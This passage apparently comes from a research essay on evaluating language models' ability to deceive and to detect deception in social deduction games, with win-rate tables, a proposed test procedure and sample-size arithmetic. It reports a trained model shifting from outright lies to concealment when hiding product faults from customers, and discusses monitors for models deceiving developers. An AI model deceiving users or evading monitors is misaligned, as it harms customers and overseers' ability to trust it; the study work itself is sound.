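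Two other projects trained both factions in Werewolf, but neither shows how training in one role affects play in the other. *AgentJet* (2026) reports a success rate of 64.7 per cent after training the werewolves and between 30.5 and 37 per cent after training the villagers in several ways. These rates reflect how difficult each side is to play. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model learned by playing every seat, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. Because the model had practised both roles, the gain cannot be attributed to either one alone.

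The most detailed results by role come from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the winning players in Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for winning against Gemma-3-27B. The test added three games not used in training (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon) and a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the win rates over all six games, with each rate based on 360 games.

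| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

Imitation improved both sides against both opponents. It also cut the share of incoherent messages from 17 to 5 per cent, so much of the improvement may come from better general play. With reinforcement learning, the majority then gained another 16 percentage points against the new opponent by the 180th update, while the hidden side gained nothing. This difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

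The model seems to have learned widely effective ways of finding opponents, but ways of hiding that work mainly against Gemma. Its votes became more accurate even in games it had not trained on, where the share cast against hidden players rose from 47 to 64 per cent. As a hidden player, it more often accused players it knew to be innocent and told fewer outright falsehoods.

Between the 180th and 240th updates, the model's results against Gemma improved by 5 points on the majority side and fell by more than 10 on the hidden side. Most of the loss came from Resistance and Chameleon, which were not part of the training, so it may not reflect a trade-off between detecting and deceiving. Spies stopped sabotaging many missions, and Chameleons who had been caught made nonsensical guesses at the secret word. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely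 to its training games.

These results suggest that deceiving and detecting can change at different rates within one model. They don't show whether practice at one improves the other, because the researchers report no version trained on only one side. The separate figures for each side also come from a single main training run, and a repeat of that run lost its gains in the new games by the 180th update.

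### A procedure for testing both

An evaluation that can score each skill, and also show how they are related, would include these steps:

1. Test every model in both roles, with the same instructions and the same number of games in each.
2. Use a fixed pool of opponents, as Mini-Mafia did, and exclude games between copies of one model. Keep some opponents out of any training, since a model may have learned to fool only the ones it has practised against.
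3. Measure skill and propensity separately. Tell each model when to lie in one set of games, and let it choose in another.
4. Ask each model in private for its verdict on every other player. Count false accusations as well as caught liars, and report d′.
5. Repeat the whole test with new games and reworded instructions, and report how well the scores from the repeats agree.
6. Include several games that differ in how much depends on talk. Check in each that deceivers can't usually win without fooling anyone.
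7. Publish both scores for every model, and give each correlation with its confidence interval, before and after controlling for general ability.

The first five steps are useful even for a developer who has only one model to test. The correlation requires many models, and the number depends on how strong a relationship the study needs to detect. The usual approximation is

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]²

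where z is Fisher's transformation of the true correlation. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. For a true correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549. Dividing 2.80 by 0.549 gives 5.1, whose square is 26, so the study needs about 30 models. It would need about 85 for a true correlation of 0.3 and 14 for one of 0.7. With ten models and a true correlation of 0.5, the chance of a significant result is only about 31 per cent.

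A study of thirty models could distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero but not measure it precisely, since the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.17 to 0.73. An evaluator who wanted to drop one of the two tests would need much stronger evidence. Showing that the correlation is above 0.8 would take about 60 models, even if the true value were 0.9.

These figures assume scores without noise. With 500 games per role, as in Mini-Mafia, noise raises the requirement from 30 models to about 34, or 34,000 games in total. With only 100 games per role, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.38, and the study would need about 53 models but only 10,600 games. Testing more models with fewer games each therefore takes fewer games in total, as long as the extra models are not close relatives of those already in the study. In practice, finding such models may be harder than running more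 games.

### From games to other work

A high deceiving score shows that a model can mislead the opponents it faced under the rules of that game. It is reasonable to treat such a model as potentially deceptive elsewhere and to test it further. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model can't deceive, because the model may have been unwilling to lie or badly suited to the game. If a model's gains against Gemma-3-27B don't carry over to Qwen3.8-27B in the same six games, there is also little reason to assume that its score predicts how well it would deceive people.

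Lies in games also differ from the lies that developers worry about most. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model may appear to deceive when it is playing a role or trying to follow instructions. Detecting this may be useful, but may reveal little about detecting deliberate, strategic deception. In Werewolf, the wolves lie as part of the game, and everyone knows that some players are lying. A model that deceived its developer to pursue its own goal would be going against its instructions, and the developer might not expect it.

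The rarity of deception creates a further problem for a monitor. In six-player Werewolf, where two of a villager's five fellow players are wolves, a model that accuses 60 per cent of liars and 20 per cent of honest players would be right in two-thirds of its accusations. If only one message in 100 were deceptive, the same model would be right in about 3 per cent of them. A monitor outside games would therefore need a far lower false-alarm rate, and it should be tested on material in which deception is about as rare as it will be in use.

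Some evidence suggests that habits from games carry over to other settings. He, Li and colleagues tested their models with AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. The untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62 per cent of 290 conversations. This fell to 47 per cent after imitation and 31 per cent after 240 updates of reinforcement learning. However, from imitation to the end of training, partial lies, such as concealment and vague answers, rose from 27 to 45 per cent, and fully truthful conversations did not increase. Training in games changed how the model deceived in this setting, but the test doesn't show whether the new tactics would fool people better. It measures what a model chooses to do, and another language model played the customer and judged the answers.

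The direct way to find out how far game scores carry over to real work is to give the same models two more tests based on such work. One could measure how well a model hides a fault from a reviewer, and the other how well it finds faults that other models have hidden. If game scores carry over, each should predict the matching work score better than a test of general ability does. If the deceiving score predicted both work scores equally well, the game would probably measure general ability or a skill common to both roles.
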